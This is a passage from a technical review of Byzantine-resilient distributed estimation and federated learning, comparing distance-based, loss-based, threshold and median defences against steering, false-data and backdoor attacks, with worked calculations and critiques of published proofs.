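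Li and colleagues consider an honest node connected to a group of captured nodes but not to the attacker, and suppose that it has also converged to a false value. One side of the averaging equation is then a constant that depends on the false values, while the other consists of random corrections. The two sides can be equal only if both are zero. They conclude that the node must give the captured nodes no weight and be at its true target, where its corrections disappear.

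This argument is heuristic. With a constant step size, measurement noise keeps the corrections above zero even at the true target, so no node's estimate ever becomes constant. Taken strictly, the argument would also rule out convergence to the truth. A better question is how far the captured nodes shift the honest node's average estimate.

A rough calculation with the running example's numbers suggests that the claim is a good approximation only when a node has few captured neighbours. If all of a node's neighbours are captured and send values near a false one 0.57 away, a single neighbour would shift the node's average estimate by about 0.006, which is small compared with its typical noise error of 0.042. Ten would shift it by about 0.08. With roughly fifteen or more, the node's own measurements could no longer balance the pull, and its estimate would also end up near the false value. Free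 neighbours counteract the pull, which may be why the simulations do not show this effect.

The argument also assumes that the captured nodes' estimates have stopped changing. But the attacker can move these estimates along any path, so it could keep them close to a more distant node's estimate and gradually lead that node away. This would be less effective than steering the node directly, because the captured nodes add their own noisy corrections to everything they send. Neither team tests this attack. Yu and colleagues cite the claim about immediate neighbours without giving a new proof.

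### How many nodes an attacker needs

If each compromised node can capture all its neighbours but nothing beyond them, an attacker must compromise a dominating set to capture the whole network, meaning a set of nodes such that every other node has at least one neighbour in it. In a star-shaped network, the central node alone is a dominating set. In a chain of 99 nodes, the smallest dominating set has 33 nodes, because each node can cover at most itself and the nodes on either side.

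Finding the smallest dominating set is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This difficulty gives little protection in practice because greedy methods work well, as Li and colleagues note. A greedy method might repeatedly pick the node that covers the most uncovered nodes.

They also prove that several compromised nodes sending the same message to one victim have the same effect as a single one. The proof applies in the limit where the attackers have all the weight, so adding more attackers only divides it further. Before that point, a second attacker helps somewhat. In the numerical example, it would raise the attackers' combined weight from 95.8% to 97.9% and let them use a larger attack step.

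Li and colleagues state that a dominating set is necessary and sufficient for capturing the whole network. It is sufficient because the attacker can target every victim directly, as long as it can meet the distance condition for each one. The claim that it is necessary depends on a heuristic claim that damage stops at immediate neighbours. The size of the smallest dominating set is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many nodes an attacker needs, but not a guaranteed minimum.

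An attacker can control a dominating set even when the F-local bound holds with F = 1. If it compromises the second node of the 99-node chain and every third node after that, each of the 66 honest nodes has exactly one Byzantine neighbour, and the attacker can steer them all. Limiting the number of Byzantine neighbours therefore does not by itself protect nodes that use distance-based weights, because a single such neighbour can steer a node. The bound becomes useful when a node uses it to decide how many messages to discard, as in the defence that Li and colleagues propose.

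## Discarding a fixed number of suspect neighbours

Li and colleagues propose a defence called R-DLMSAW (resilient diffusion LMS with adaptive weights). Each node still uses distance-based weights, but first discards the messages from F neighbours so that they cannot influence it. F is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours the designer expects.

The idea comes from trimming filters, but dropping the most distant estimates would not stop a steering attacker, whose message is usually the closest. R-DLMSAW therefore chooses which neighbours to drop using a cost calculated partly from the node's own measurements.

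### How R-DLMSAW works

In each round, a node does the following:

1. It corrects its estimate, receives its neighbours' estimates and updates their running average distances, as before.
2. It stores the new measurement and deletes the oldest one. In the simulations, it always holds the latest 100.
3. For each estimate ψₗ, it calculates J(ψₗ), the average squared error that this estimate makes in predicting the stored measurements.
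4. It lists every set of F neighbours it could drop. For each set, it works out the distance-based weights of the remaining estimates and adds up aₗ²J(ψₗ). This total is meant to show how badly the combined estimate would predict the node's data.
5. It drops the set that gives the lowest total and averages the rest.

If F is at least the number of neighbours, the node uses only its own estimate.

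A node with 10 neighbours and F = 3 has to compare 120 sets in every round. With 20 neighbours and F = 5, it has to compare 15,504. These counts assume that the node always keeps its own estimate. In the paper's notation, a node is its own neighbour, so the algorithm, read literally, could also drop the node's own estimate, which is the only one an attacker cannot forge.

*Resilient Distributed Diffusion for Multi-task Estimation*, the conference version, excludes this case and uses a rule that needs less computation. It scores each neighbour by J(ψₗ)/sₗ², where sₗ is the running average of the squared distance, and drops the F neighbours with the highest scores. Since a small distance makes the score very large, the rule mostly removes the nearest neighbours. Li and colleagues describe this rule as resilient to one specific type of attack, and the rule that compares all sets as resilient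 to any type.

### What the cost formula measures

The combined estimate's prediction error is the weighted average of the individual prediction errors. Squaring that average produces the terms aₗ²J(ψₗ) and also cross terms, which multiply one neighbour's error by another's. Li and colleagues leave out the cross terms. That would be correct if the errors were unrelated, but the node compares every estimate with the same measurements, so every error contains the same measurement noise v:

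dₖ − uₖ·ψₗ = v + uₖ·(w − ψₗ).

For measurement vectors of unit variance, the two costs are

actual cost = σ² + ‖w − Σₗ aₗψₗ‖²

formula = Σₗ aₗ² (σ² + ‖w − ψₗ‖²).

Suppose ten estimates are all exactly right and have equal weights. The actual cost is then the noise variance, which is 0.175 in the running example, and no choice of neighbours can reduce it. The formula gives 0.0175, a tenth of the actual cost.

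When all the estimates are fairly close to the truth, the formula is roughly σ² times the sum of the squared weights. Equal weights minimise that sum, so the rule tends to drop whichever neighbour makes the weights most unequal, and how well each neighbour's estimate predicts the data has little effect on the choice.

This is enough to catch the basic steering attack. In the earlier numerical example, the attacker had 95.8% of the weight. Dropping the attacker gives a formula cost of 0.149, while dropping an honest neighbour gives 0.161, so the node discards the attacker. The actual costs of the two choices are almost identical.

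### The resilience proof

Li and colleagues state that R-DLMSAW is resilient to any falsified message if no honest node has more than F Byzantine neighbours. They argue that the node keeps an attacker's message only if doing so gives a lower cost than keeping some honest neighbour's message, and that a message that lowers the cost does no damage. The attacker wants to raise the cost, so its best strategy is to send messages that the node discards. The network then runs ordinary diffusion with a few links missing, which they say still converges.

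The proof's weak step is its inference that lower-cost messages are harmless. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues say the attacker wants to bring the victim's estimate to a chosen false value, but the proof assumes the attacker wants to maximise the victim's cost. An attacker with the original aim has good reason to send messages that appear low-cost.

A small example, calculated here from the published formula, shows that the claim fails as stated. The victim has two neighbours, one Byzantine and one honest but tracking the other target, and F = 1. The victim's own corrections are typically about 0.006 long. The attacker always sends a message 0.003 from the victim's last estimate, towards the false value.

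| Neighbour dropped | Weights of the remaining estimates | Formula cost |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantine | Victim's own estimate, almost 100% | 0.175 |
| Honest, other target | Attacker 80%, victim's own estimate 20% | 0.119 |

The node drops the honest neighbour and keeps the attacker, which moves the node 0.0024 per round towards the false value. Even when the node is 0.57 from the truth, its own measurements pull it back by only about 0.001 per round, so the attacker can move it all the way across the map. The conference version's rule, which needs less computation, would have dropped the attacker here because its message is by far the closest.

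Attackers can do limited damage under either rule when the victim has many honest neighbours. In the fully connected ten-node network, suppose the Byzantine node sends every victim a message about 0.006 from that victim's last estimate, which is as far away as an honest message, but always in the same direction. Neither rule can easily distinguish it from an honest node. If the nodes drop an honest neighbour instead, the attacker keeps about a ninth of the weight, and the honest nodes end up about 0.074 from the truth, compared with 0.042 for a node working alone. So R-DLMSAW can do worse than no cooperation, although Li and colleagues conclude that it never does. A smaller step size does not reduce this error, because it shrinks the attacker's permitted distance and the honest corrections by the same factor.

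The argument is sound if the node uses the actual cost, which is the noise variance plus the squared error of the combined estimate. At least one of the sets it tries discarding contains all its Byzantine neighbours. The node chooses the set with the lowest cost, so its result is at least as close to the truth as an average of honest messages. A node could get near this ideal by testing each combined estimate on its stored data, since this test automatically includes the cross terms. With 100 stored measurements, however, sampling noise would hide a harmful shift until the node's estimate was off by roughly 0.042, about the error it would have alone.

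The assumption about F matters just as much. If two Byzantine neighbours send the same steering message to a node with F = 1, the node can remove only one, and the other can still steer it.

The last step, that diffusion survives missing links, is the safest. A node that loses all its neighbours can still estimate its target from its own data, only less accurately. The paper's formal definition of resilience would require the estimate to settle exactly on the true value, which it never does.

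### Simulations with different values of F

Li and colleagues tested R-DLMSAW on the same 100-node network, in which no honest node has more than one Byzantine neighbour. The MSD was lowest with F = 1, when the honest nodes cut every link to the attackers and converged to their correct targets. As F rose, the nodes discarded more honest neighbours and the MSD increased. At F = 5, it was almost the same as without cooperation.

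The nodes also resisted the weak attacker. With F = 1, none of them converged to the false value, and the MSD lay between that of nodes working alone and that of diffusion without an attack. Some links to Byzantine nodes survived. Li and colleagues explain that these nodes sent messages with a lower cost than an honest neighbour's and were therefore behaving harmlessly. That was true in this run, but these attackers were not trying to pass the filter. The conference version discusses an attacker that tries to avoid removal, but dismisses it with the same cost argument and does not simulate it.

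The results are good evidence that removing suspect neighbours stops the original steering attack, but they do not show what an attacker could achieve if it knew the rule.

### The price of a large F

Removing too many links can split the network into pieces that no longer exchange information. If piece j contains |Sⱼ| of the N nodes, Li and colleagues estimate the average MSD as

MSD after splitting ≈ (μM/2N) Σⱼ (1/|Sⱼ|) Σₖ σₖ²,

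where the inner sum covers the nodes in piece j. If all nodes have the same noise variance, this simplifies to the MSD of the whole network multiplied by the number of pieces, whatever their sizes. Cutting a single node off a 100-node network therefore doubles the average, because that node's error is a hundred times larger than before.

The formula assumes perfect cooperation within each connected piece, so it omits the loss from dropped links that don't split a piece. It also assumes that the pieces stay fixed, although each node chooses which neighbours to drop anew each round.

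Li and colleagues suggest that a node find F by trial. It first estimates its target without cooperating and records how well this estimate predicts its data. It then cooperates with F = 0. If the cooperative estimate predicts the data less well, the node concludes that a Byzantine neighbour is affecting it, raises F by one and tries again.

This procedure easily detects a full capture. A node whose estimate is held 0.57 from the truth has an expected squared prediction error of about 0.495, compared with 0.177 when it works alone. But an estimation error of 0.074 raises the expected squared prediction error only to about 0.180, and a node would need roughly a thousand measurements or more to detect the difference reliably. An attacker could also behave well until the trial is over. A node can guard against that by keeping its solo estimate running permanently and repeating the comparison.

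### Impulsive noise and an attack together

R-DLMSAW corrects its estimate with ordinary LMS, so one very large measurement error can make a node's estimate very inaccurate even if all its neighbours are honest. Yu and colleagues add neighbour removal to their correction for impulsive noise, which uses the Geman–McClure estimator.

Yu and colleagues assume that each honest node has at most one Byzantine neighbour, and drop the single neighbour that scores highest under the rule that needs less computation. They justify the assumption by citing Li and colleagues' claims that extra attackers add nothing and that damage stops at immediate neighbours. But these claims show at most that an attacker does not need a second node next to the victim. An attacker facing a filter that removes exactly one neighbour would want a second node there, because one of the two would remain. Yu and colleagues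 note that the method extends to F attackers if each node drops F neighbours.

The pseudocode includes the node itself in the search for the highest score. An implementation should exclude the node from this search. Otherwise, an attacker could place its message slightly farther away than the node's own correction, causing the node to drop its own estimate and keep the attacker's.

The simulations used the same 64-node network as before. One per cent of measurements contained an extra error with 10,000 times the usual noise variance. The combined method isolated both attackers, and all honest nodes converged to their correct targets, with a lower MSD than nodes that used the Geman–McClure correction alone. Neighbour removal with ordinary LMS and the Geman–McClure correction with cooperation but no removal both diverged. The result was similar when nodes with different targets were intermixed,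 although some honest nodes may then lose all their neighbours and have to continue alone. The method also worked in the 36-node test on radio-frequency use.

The extra work is modest. With ten estimates to combine and two unknowns, a node needs 137 multiplications per round instead of 29.

Yu and colleagues also derive a formula for the final MSD, which closely matches the simulations. The derivation covers the honest nodes after they have removed the attackers, and treats the combination weights as statistically independent of the estimates. It does not show whether removal will succeed against an attacker that chooses its messages to influence the weights.

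### Thresholds instead of a fixed number

A node that always drops F neighbours loses honest ones whenever fewer than F are hostile. Detection methods avoid this by rejecting a neighbour only when its message fails a test.

*Resilient Distributed Estimation Through Adversary Detection* (Chen, Kar and Moura, 2017) gives the clearest guarantee. Each node measures only part of the unknown quantity and needs the other nodes to determine the rest. In each round, a node moves its estimate towards its neighbours' estimates by a fixed fraction of the difference, and towards the running average of its own measurements by another fixed fraction. It raises a flag if any neighbour's estimate differs from its own by more than a threshold, which shrinks towards zero over time.

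Chen, Kar and Moura prove that if the honest nodes form a connected network and their measurements together determine the unknown, either some honest node raises a flag or all honest estimates converge to the truth. An undetected message must lie within the threshold, and because the fraction is fixed, the message's pull shrinks as the threshold does. The pull of the honest measurements does not shrink in this way, so it eventually outweighs that of undetected messages. Unlike with distance-based weights, coming closer gives an attacker no extra weight.

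If the honest nodes' measurements do not determine the unknown value, attackers can act as though it were a different value that fits those measurements equally well. The honest nodes then receive exactly what they would receive if the false value were true, so no test could distinguish the two cases.

The simulations show both cases. Of 500 nodes, 340 measured a target's x and y coordinates and 160 measured its height.

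| Hostile nodes | Their behaviour | Flags | Honest estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 160 height sensors | Report a false height | None | Converge to the false height |
| 80 height sensors | Report a false height | Raised | Wrong |
| 80 height sensors | Stay within the threshold | None | Converge to the truth |

In the second case, detection did not repair the estimates, since the algorithm raises an alarm but does not remove the attacker. Chen, Kar and Moura also assume that attackers never raise false alarms. Without that assumption, a single attacker could keep the whole network on alert.

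A constant K controls how slowly the threshold shrinks. A larger K reduces false alarms but lets attackers do more damage undetected over any limited period. To guarantee almost no false alarms, the proof requires K between about 1,000 and 2,000, although values up to 8 were enough in simulations of 1,500 rounds.

Diffusion LMS cannot adopt the shrinking threshold unchanged. Its constant step size lets it follow moving targets but also keeps honest messages about 0.006 apart in the running example, so a threshold below that level would keep causing false alarms. In a multi-task network, honest neighbours with different targets would also cause false alarms.

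### Other tests, and attackers that know them

Another approach compares a node's cooperative estimate with one it makes alone. Yu and colleagues describe an earlier secure form of diffusion LMS as a hybrid of cooperative and solo estimation. The solo estimate is a useful reference because neighbours cannot influence it, but it is noisy. If a node in the running example tolerated deviations of up to three times its typical solo error, an attacker could keep the node's estimate about 0.125 from the true value without detection. An attacker that falsifies the node's own measurements could also shift the reference.

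Choosing a threshold is difficult even with a formal theory of detection. *An Adversary-Resilient Doubly-Compressed Diffusion LMS Algorithm for Distributed Estimation* derives its detector from a Bayesian test of whether a message is more likely to have come from an honest node or an adversary. The resulting detector again compares a distance with a threshold, which supports the tests that earlier designers had chosen by intuition. But the best thresholds depend on quantities the node does not know, so the algorithm uses approximations. In simulations, it eventually performed as well as an algorithm that knew the adversaries in advance.

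Recent designs use more of a node's history. In the memory-based method of Li, Hu and colleagues, a node draws a boundary around recently accepted messages and rejects those outside it. A neighbour gains a reputation point for each accepted message and loses one for each rejected message, and the node communicates only with the neighbours that have the best recent records. All accepted messages get equal weight, so a very close message gets no extra weight. But the memory holds only accepted messages from the last few rounds, so an attacker that changes its messages slowly may be able to shift the boundary. The method also assumes that fewer than half of a node's neighbours are under attack. In tests with 15 nodes and random false data, it matched a standard multi-task algorithm with half the communication.

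*A Dynamically Weighted ADMM Framework for Byzantine Resilience* (2025) changes the links between nodes according to their total past disagreement. ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, lets nodes solve a shared optimisation problem by alternating between local solutions and corrections for disagreement. The tests used ten nodes, with Byzantine nodes that added either a steadily growing error or random noise, neither of which adapts to the defence. *Tight Convergence Rates for Online Distributed Linear Estimation with Adversarial Measurements* (2026) proves convergence rates for an algorithm that uses the structure of the estimation problem instead of filtering.

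Some attacks on related systems are designed to evade detectors. *Secure Distributed Consensus Estimation under False Data Injection Attacks* (2025) studies sensors that track a changing system and test incoming data with chi-squared detectors, which raise an alarm when the data differ too much from what the sensor predicted. The attacker alters messages in transit to pass these tests, and the paper calls a filter insecure if its error can then grow without limit. Many small discrepancies can add up, as with steering, although the filter is not diffusion LMS.

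A test that also tracks direction would make this harder. Doostmohammadian and colleagues distinguish stateless detectors from stateful ones, which carry information over from earlier rounds. In the ten-node attack above, the hostile messages deviate by 0.006 in the same direction every round, which adds up to 0.6 over 100 rounds. Honest deviations of the same size typically add up to about 0.06. To stay hidden for that long, the attacker would have to reduce its steady push to about a tenth and randomize the rest of its movement. By the same rough calculation, the honest nodes would then be off by about 0.007, less than their ordinary error from noise.

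## Weighting neighbours by their error on a node's own data

Distance-based weights compare each message with the victim's own estimate, which a steering attacker has already moved. A node's own measurements are a safer standard, provided that the attacker cannot alter them. Li, Abbas and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Byzantine Resilient Distributed Multi-Task Learning*, build a loss-based rule on this idea. In each round, a node does the following:

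1. It corrects its estimate and receives its neighbours' estimates, as in ordinary diffusion LMS.
2. It uses every estimate, including its own, to predict its own data, and records how large the errors are.
3. It ignores any neighbour whose estimate does worse than its own.
4. It averages the remaining estimates, with weights proportional to the inverse of their loss.

The designer doesn't have to choose F, and the computation grows linearly with the number of neighbours, whereas R-DLMSAW may have to compare thousands of sets. A node's own estimate always passes the node's test, so the node never drops it.

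### From distance to loss

Let R(ψ) be the expected loss of an estimate ψ, which is its average loss over unlimited new data from the node's own source. In the running example, this is again σ² + ‖ψ − w‖², the noise variance plus the squared distance to the target.

The node wants weights that bring the average close to its target w. Li and colleagues start from the same simplified problem that leads to distance-based weights, which is to minimise the sum of aₗ²‖ψₗ − w‖². They then replace the unknown distances with an upper bound. The bound requires R to be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in every direction with a curvature of at least some positive number m. Since R has zero slope at its minimum w,

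R(ψ) − R(w) ≥ (m/2) ‖ψ − w‖²,

and therefore

‖ψ − w‖² ≤ (2/m) [R(ψ) − R(w)].

An estimate with little excess loss must be close to the target. The node can therefore minimise the sum of aₗ²[R(ψₗ) − R(w)] instead. Li and colleagues set R(w) to zero on the grounds that it is small compared with the other losses. The minimum is then where aₗR(ψₗ) is the same for every neighbour, which gives

aₗ = [1/R(ψₗ)] / Σₚ [1/R(ψₚ)].

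With noisy measurements, R(w) is not small. In the running example it is 0.175, so an accurate neighbour has a loss of about 0.177 and a neighbour 0.57 from the target has a loss of 0.495. The inaccurate neighbour gets 36% as much weight as the accurate one. In the fully connected ten-node network, a rough calculation suggests that one node stuck at that false value would pull the other nine about 90% of the way towards that value. Distance-based weights handle this fault far better, so the new rule's protection must come from ignoring the neighbours that do worse.

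### The guarantee

The proof depends on the loss function being convex, which means that the loss of a weighted average is never greater than the weighted average of the losses. Every estimate that passes the filter has a loss no greater than the node's own, so the combined estimate's loss is also no greater than the node's own. This is true for any weights and any number of Byzantine neighbours.

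R-DLMSAW's proof also relied on the claim that a message with a low cost is harmless, but its cost formula left out the cross terms. The claim is sound here because convexity keeps the combined estimate's loss at or below the weighted average of the individual losses, and the node compares each neighbour's loss with its own.

The theorem adds the effect of the correction step. With a small constant step size μ, the node's expected excess loss settles at no more than

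μLG/(2m),

where L is the largest curvature of R and G measures the noise in the corrections. This is the standard bound for a node that learns alone. If all of a node's neighbours are Byzantine, it keeps the same guarantee. In the running example, the bound corresponds to an MSD of 0.0035, about twice what a node working alone actually achieves.

The rule also stops the basic steering attack. Suppose the attacker has already moved its victim 0.28 from the target and sends a message slightly further away. The expected loss is about 0.255 for that message and about 0.253 for the victim's corrected estimate, which has moved towards the target, so the victim ignores the attacker. Noise sometimes reverses this order, but the attacker then gets only about as much weight as the victim gives itself, because their losses are almost equal. A message gets no extra weight for being very close to the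 victim's estimate, and the victim's own data easily outweigh the attacker's small push.

### Experiments with random false values

Li and colleagues compared their rule with equal weights, distance-based weights and no cooperation in three experiments.

| Task | Nodes | Differences between nodes | Byzantine messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a target | 100 | Four targets | Random coordinates between 15 and 16 |
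| Recognising activities from phone sensors | 30, one per person | Each person moves differently, and ten have about a tenth as much data | Model parameters between 0 and 0.1 |
| Classifying images of digits | 10 | Half have handwritten digits, half have synthetic digits on random backgrounds | Model parameters between 0 and 0.1 |

The activity task used a linear model to distinguish six activities, such as walking upstairs and lying down. The digit task used a convolutional neural network, whose loss is not convex, so the theorem does not apply to it.

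The loss-based rule outperformed the alternatives in all three tasks, with and without Byzantine nodes. In the activity task it still matched solo learning when 29 of the 30 nodes were Byzantine, and in the digit task it did so with only one honest node left in each group. Cooperation helped most where some nodes had learned much better models than others. Nodes with few synthetic digits improved by using better-trained neighbours, and nodes that were already doing well did no worse.

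The attacks were easy to detect. The four targets are near the corners of a square, and the false coordinates are near its centre, almost seven units from each target. A classifier with small random parameters does little better than guessing, so a node can reject it as soon as its own model has learned something. None of the Byzantine nodes adapted its messages to the victim or to the rule, and the experiments did not include the steering attack that motivated the work. The experiments give good evidence that the rule finds useful neighbours and rejects useless ones, but little evidence about how it handles a strategic attacker.

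The next three subsections examine what such an attacker could do, using illustrative calculations derived from the rule, not results from Li and colleagues.

### Scores that lag behind the messages

The theorem assumes that the node knows each estimate's exact expected loss. In practice, the node keeps a running average of the losses it observes, with the same kind of forgetting factor as in distance-based weights. Here too, a neighbour that has behaved well can send one very bad message before its score catches up. Suppose the forgetting factor ν is 0.01, the node's own score stays at 1.0 and the attacker's score is 0.9. The attacker passes as long as

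0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × latest loss ≤ 1.0,

so a message with a loss of 10.9 still gets through. If the attacker is the only neighbour, it receives half the weight. With squared error, unit-variance data and an honest estimate that was exactly right, the victim's expected loss would jump from 1.0 to about 3.5.

A larger forgetting factor reduces the problem. With the same scores, the highest loss that passes is 2.9 at ν = 0.05 and 1.9 at ν = 0.1, the two values in the experiments. But a larger factor also makes the scores noisier, because each one depends on fewer measurements. A better remedy is to test every new message on a batch of stored measurements, so that a neighbour's earlier good messages can't help a bad one pass.

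The node should also test messages on data that the attacker hasn't seen. In the target problem, a single measurement fits every position on a line. A strong attacker that sees the measurement before sending its message can therefore choose a point far along that line and receive a loss of zero.

### Errors that the data barely reveal

A node's data may constrain an estimate well in one direction and poorly in another. For example, if a sensor always sees its target due east, its distance measurements reveal errors in the east–west coordinate but barely reveal that an estimate is too far north.

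The eigenvalues of the average of uuᵀ measure how strongly the measurements respond to errors in different directions. An error of size s along an eigenvector adds s² times its eigenvalue to the expected squared loss, so with an eigenvalue of 0.01, a shift of 1 adds only 0.01. On the map in the running example, an estimate could be wrong by the map's full width while its expected loss rose from 0.175 to 0.185. A running average with ν = 0.1 would be so noisy that the shifted estimate would score better than the unshifted one about 30% of the time.

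An attacker can exploit this even if the node knows the losses exactly. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01, and the node uses a step size of 0.01. Its ordinary error is about 0.03 in each direction, and nearly all its excess loss comes from the direction with eigenvalue 1. An attacker whose estimate is exact in that direction can be off by about 0.3 in the other and still match the node's loss. By doing this repeatedly, it could move the node further, since the node's own data correct errors in the second direction very slowly.

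This does not contradict the theorem, which bounds prediction loss, not distance from the target. The bound also loosens in this example, because its ratio L/m rises from 1 to 100.

These numbers are realistic for the target experiment, where each node estimates one fixed target from one fixed position. A node's direction measurements vary only because of noise, which has a variance between 0.01 and 0.1, so the smaller eigenvalue should be in the same range. More varied viewpoints, for instance from a moving sensor, would make the test much stronger.

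### What "no worse than alone" permits

The guarantee protects only the performance a node could achieve alone, but nodes cooperate to do better than that. In the running example, an attacker could cancel the entire tenfold gain that ten nodes get from cooperating, and the theorem would still hold.

To cancel the gain a node gets from its honest neighbours, an attacker would send it an estimate as inaccurate as the node's own, with the error in the direction that best counteracts those neighbours. A single attacker among many honest neighbours probably can't cancel the full gain, because it gets only a share of the weight. The risk is greater when most of a node's neighbours are hostile.

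It is also greater for nodes with little data, which have the most to gain from cooperation. Their solo models are poor, so more bad messages pass the test and the guarantee is weak for them.

The filter loses some of the gain from averaging even without an attack. Suppose two nodes' estimates have independent errors of almost equal size. Averaging them would roughly halve the excess loss, but the node with the very slightly better estimate discards its neighbour's because it does slightly worse. A more tolerant filter would keep such estimates but would also let slightly harmful messages through.

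### Loss tests on fresh and trusted data

Machine-learning researchers developed similar tests for networks whose nodes train one model together. In the most common arrangement, federated learning, the nodes keep their data private and send model updates to a central server, which combines them.

In *Zeno* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018), the server scores each update by how much it lowers the loss on a small sample, minus a penalty for large updates. The server then drops a fixed number of the lowest-scoring updates and averages the rest. It draws the sample only after the updates arrive, so a faulty node can't tailor its update to the sample. It scores only the current update, which avoids the lag. The method needs only one honest node, but the designer has to set the number of dropped updates to at least the number of faulty nodes. In tests with 20 nodes, Zeno was the only rule that avoided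 complete failure when 12 of them reversed the sign of their updates. A sample of four images was enough for the score.

*Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes UBAR, a rule for networks without a server. Each node first shortlists the neighbours whose models are closest to its own, then keeps those whose models do at least as well as its own on a random sample of its training data. In networks with 30 honest nodes, UBAR was the only rule tested that still worked when half of all nodes were Byzantine, including against an attack whose messages were designed to look like honest ones.

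UBAR is weaker than the rule of Li and colleagues in three ways. If no shortlisted neighbour passes the loss test, the node uses the best of them anyway, so it can do worse than it would alone. The shortlist also favours close messages, so an attacker can get onto it by copying the victim's model. Finally, UBAR requires an estimate of the share of honest neighbours. Guo and colleagues do avoid scores based on past behaviour, which an attacker could exploit by behaving well at first.

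A server can also collect a small set of trusted data in advance. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) uses such a set to compute the server's own update. It then weights the other updates by how closely their directions agree with the server's, instead of by their loss, and scales all updates to the same length so that none can dominate. Unlike most work in this area, the experiments included attacks optimised against the defence. With 60% of nodes hostile, a model for recognising handwritten digits still had an error rate of 4%, the same as ordinary averaging without an attack.

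In *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025), the server again judges models by their loss on trusted data. It starts with the best model, adds the others to the average in order of loss, and stops at the first one that would not lower the loss of the average. Testing the average itself is useful for neural networks, because two networks can each work well while their average works badly. The result is at least as good on the trusted data as the best honest model in that round. The method coped with up to 80% hostile nodes, but these only swapped labels or added random noise. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that needs only the server and one honest node, and that faced similarly simple attacks.

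Trusted data can be far more useful for checking other nodes than for training. In *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026), a model trained on 1,500 trusted images alone reached 61% accuracy. Federated training with a trusted set of the same size reached 91%, although 60% of the nodes had swapped their labels. With only 100 trusted images, accuracy was 29% for the model trained alone and 89% for federated training. An attacker could therefore lower the federated model's accuracy by 30 points in the first case and 60 in the second before the server would do better by training alone.

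### Hidden triggers that pass a loss test

A backdoor attack trains a model to behave normally on ordinary inputs but to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (2026) writes the attacker's aim as the sum of the loss on the ordinary task, the loss on inputs with the trigger, and a penalty for looking suspicious to the defence. The attacker therefore minimises the loss on ordinary inputs, which is what a loss test measures.

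A backdoor is an extreme case of an error that is barely detectable from the data. An honest node's data contain no triggers, so the hidden behaviour adds nothing to the loss, however exactly the node measures it. The guarantee can therefore hold in full even when the attack succeeds.

*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) tested 13 defences, including UBAR, in networks without a server. Each of the 20 nodes had ten neighbours, and 15% of the nodes were hostile. The table shows the share of trigger images that the worst-affected honest node assigned to the attacker's chosen class under UBAR. The Neurotoxin attack uses a fixed trigger, while A3FL and IBA optimise theirs to get past filters.

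| Attack | Everyday photos, similar data | Everyday photos, differing data | Traffic signs, similar data | Traffic signs, differing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 13% | 23% | 5% | 7% |
| A3FL | 80% | 82% | 5% | 26% |
| IBA | 72% | 81% | 5% | 40% |

UBAR did worse than all 12 other defences against A3FL on the photos. Bouchiha and colleagues explain that its loss test helps little against targeted backdoors because hostile and honest models no longer differ in loss. Other kinds of defence were also vulnerable to backdoors, since IBA succeeded at least 67% of the time against every defence on the photos. On traffic signs with differing data, UBAR was one of three defences that kept IBA's success rate below 50%, but it also rejected useful models. Its worst-affected node classified only 80% to 83% of ordinary traffic signs correctly, compared with about 87% or higher under every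 other defence.

Li and colleagues' rule was not among the 13. Its results could differ because it has no distance-based shortlist and never has to accept a neighbour that fails its filter. But a backdoored model that does well on ordinary inputs would also pass that filter, and could even receive a larger weight than an honest model.

A defence against hidden triggers has to test something other than performance on ordinary data. In *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026), a single attacker in an undefended network of 16 nodes planted a trigger that worked more than 60% of the time on average, and more than 80% of the time at the attacker's immediate neighbours.

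In the ARGUS defence, each node searches every model it receives for a trigger, a small pattern that makes the model choose one particular answer. When it finds one, it asks the sender's other neighbours what they found. Different nodes find similar patterns when the trigger is real, whereas false alarms depend on each node's own data and look random. The node rejects the model only if enough neighbours report a similar pattern.

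The comparison between neighbours is essential. When the nodes' data differed strongly, a node that relied on its own search alone rejected 82% of all models, and its accuracy was 13 percentage points lower than with a perfect defence. With the comparison, nodes rejected 14%. In the same setting, with two attackers, ARGUS cut the trigger's success rate from 78% to 7%.

ARGUS needs a minimum number of honest neighbours around every node to confirm an alarm, which brings back an assumption that the loss-based rule had removed. It also searches only for small patterns added to an image, so it cannot detect a trigger that is an ordinary feature of the scene, such as a car of a certain colour.

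## Replacing weights with medians and other robust averages

Error-driven weights depend on how a node assesses each neighbour, and an attacker that knows the method can exploit it. Robust statistics, the study of estimates from data that may contain bad values, measures how far a minority of those values can move the result. A node that combines its neighbours' estimates with a robust average, such as the median, does not need to identify the hostile ones. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) still describes this as a common defence.

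Suppose five honest nodes send the values 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so that both the mean and the median are 1.0. If two attackers each send 100, the mean jumps to 29.3, while the median moves only to 1.1. If they each send 1.2 instead, no outlier test would flag their values, because an honest node sent the same number. The median again moves to 1.1, but the mean moves only to 1.06, so the median does worse than the mean against this less obvious attack.

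Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that a single Byzantine node that knows the other messages can set a fixed weighted average to any value it chooses. With the five honest values above, one attacker can make the mean 5 by sending 25.

### Breakdown point, efficiency and the sensitivity curve

The breakdown point is the share of bad values that an average can tolerate before those values can move it arbitrarily far. It is zero for the mean and one half for the median. In the example, four attackers can move the median no further than 1.2, but a fifth attacker that also sends 100 moves it to 50.6.

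Efficiency measures how much accuracy this protection loses when no node sends false data. It is the variance of the best possible estimate divided by the variance of the estimate being used, usually for normally distributed data. The mean has an efficiency of 1 and the median has an efficiency of 2/π, or about 0.64, so a median needs about 157 values to be as accurate as a mean of 100.

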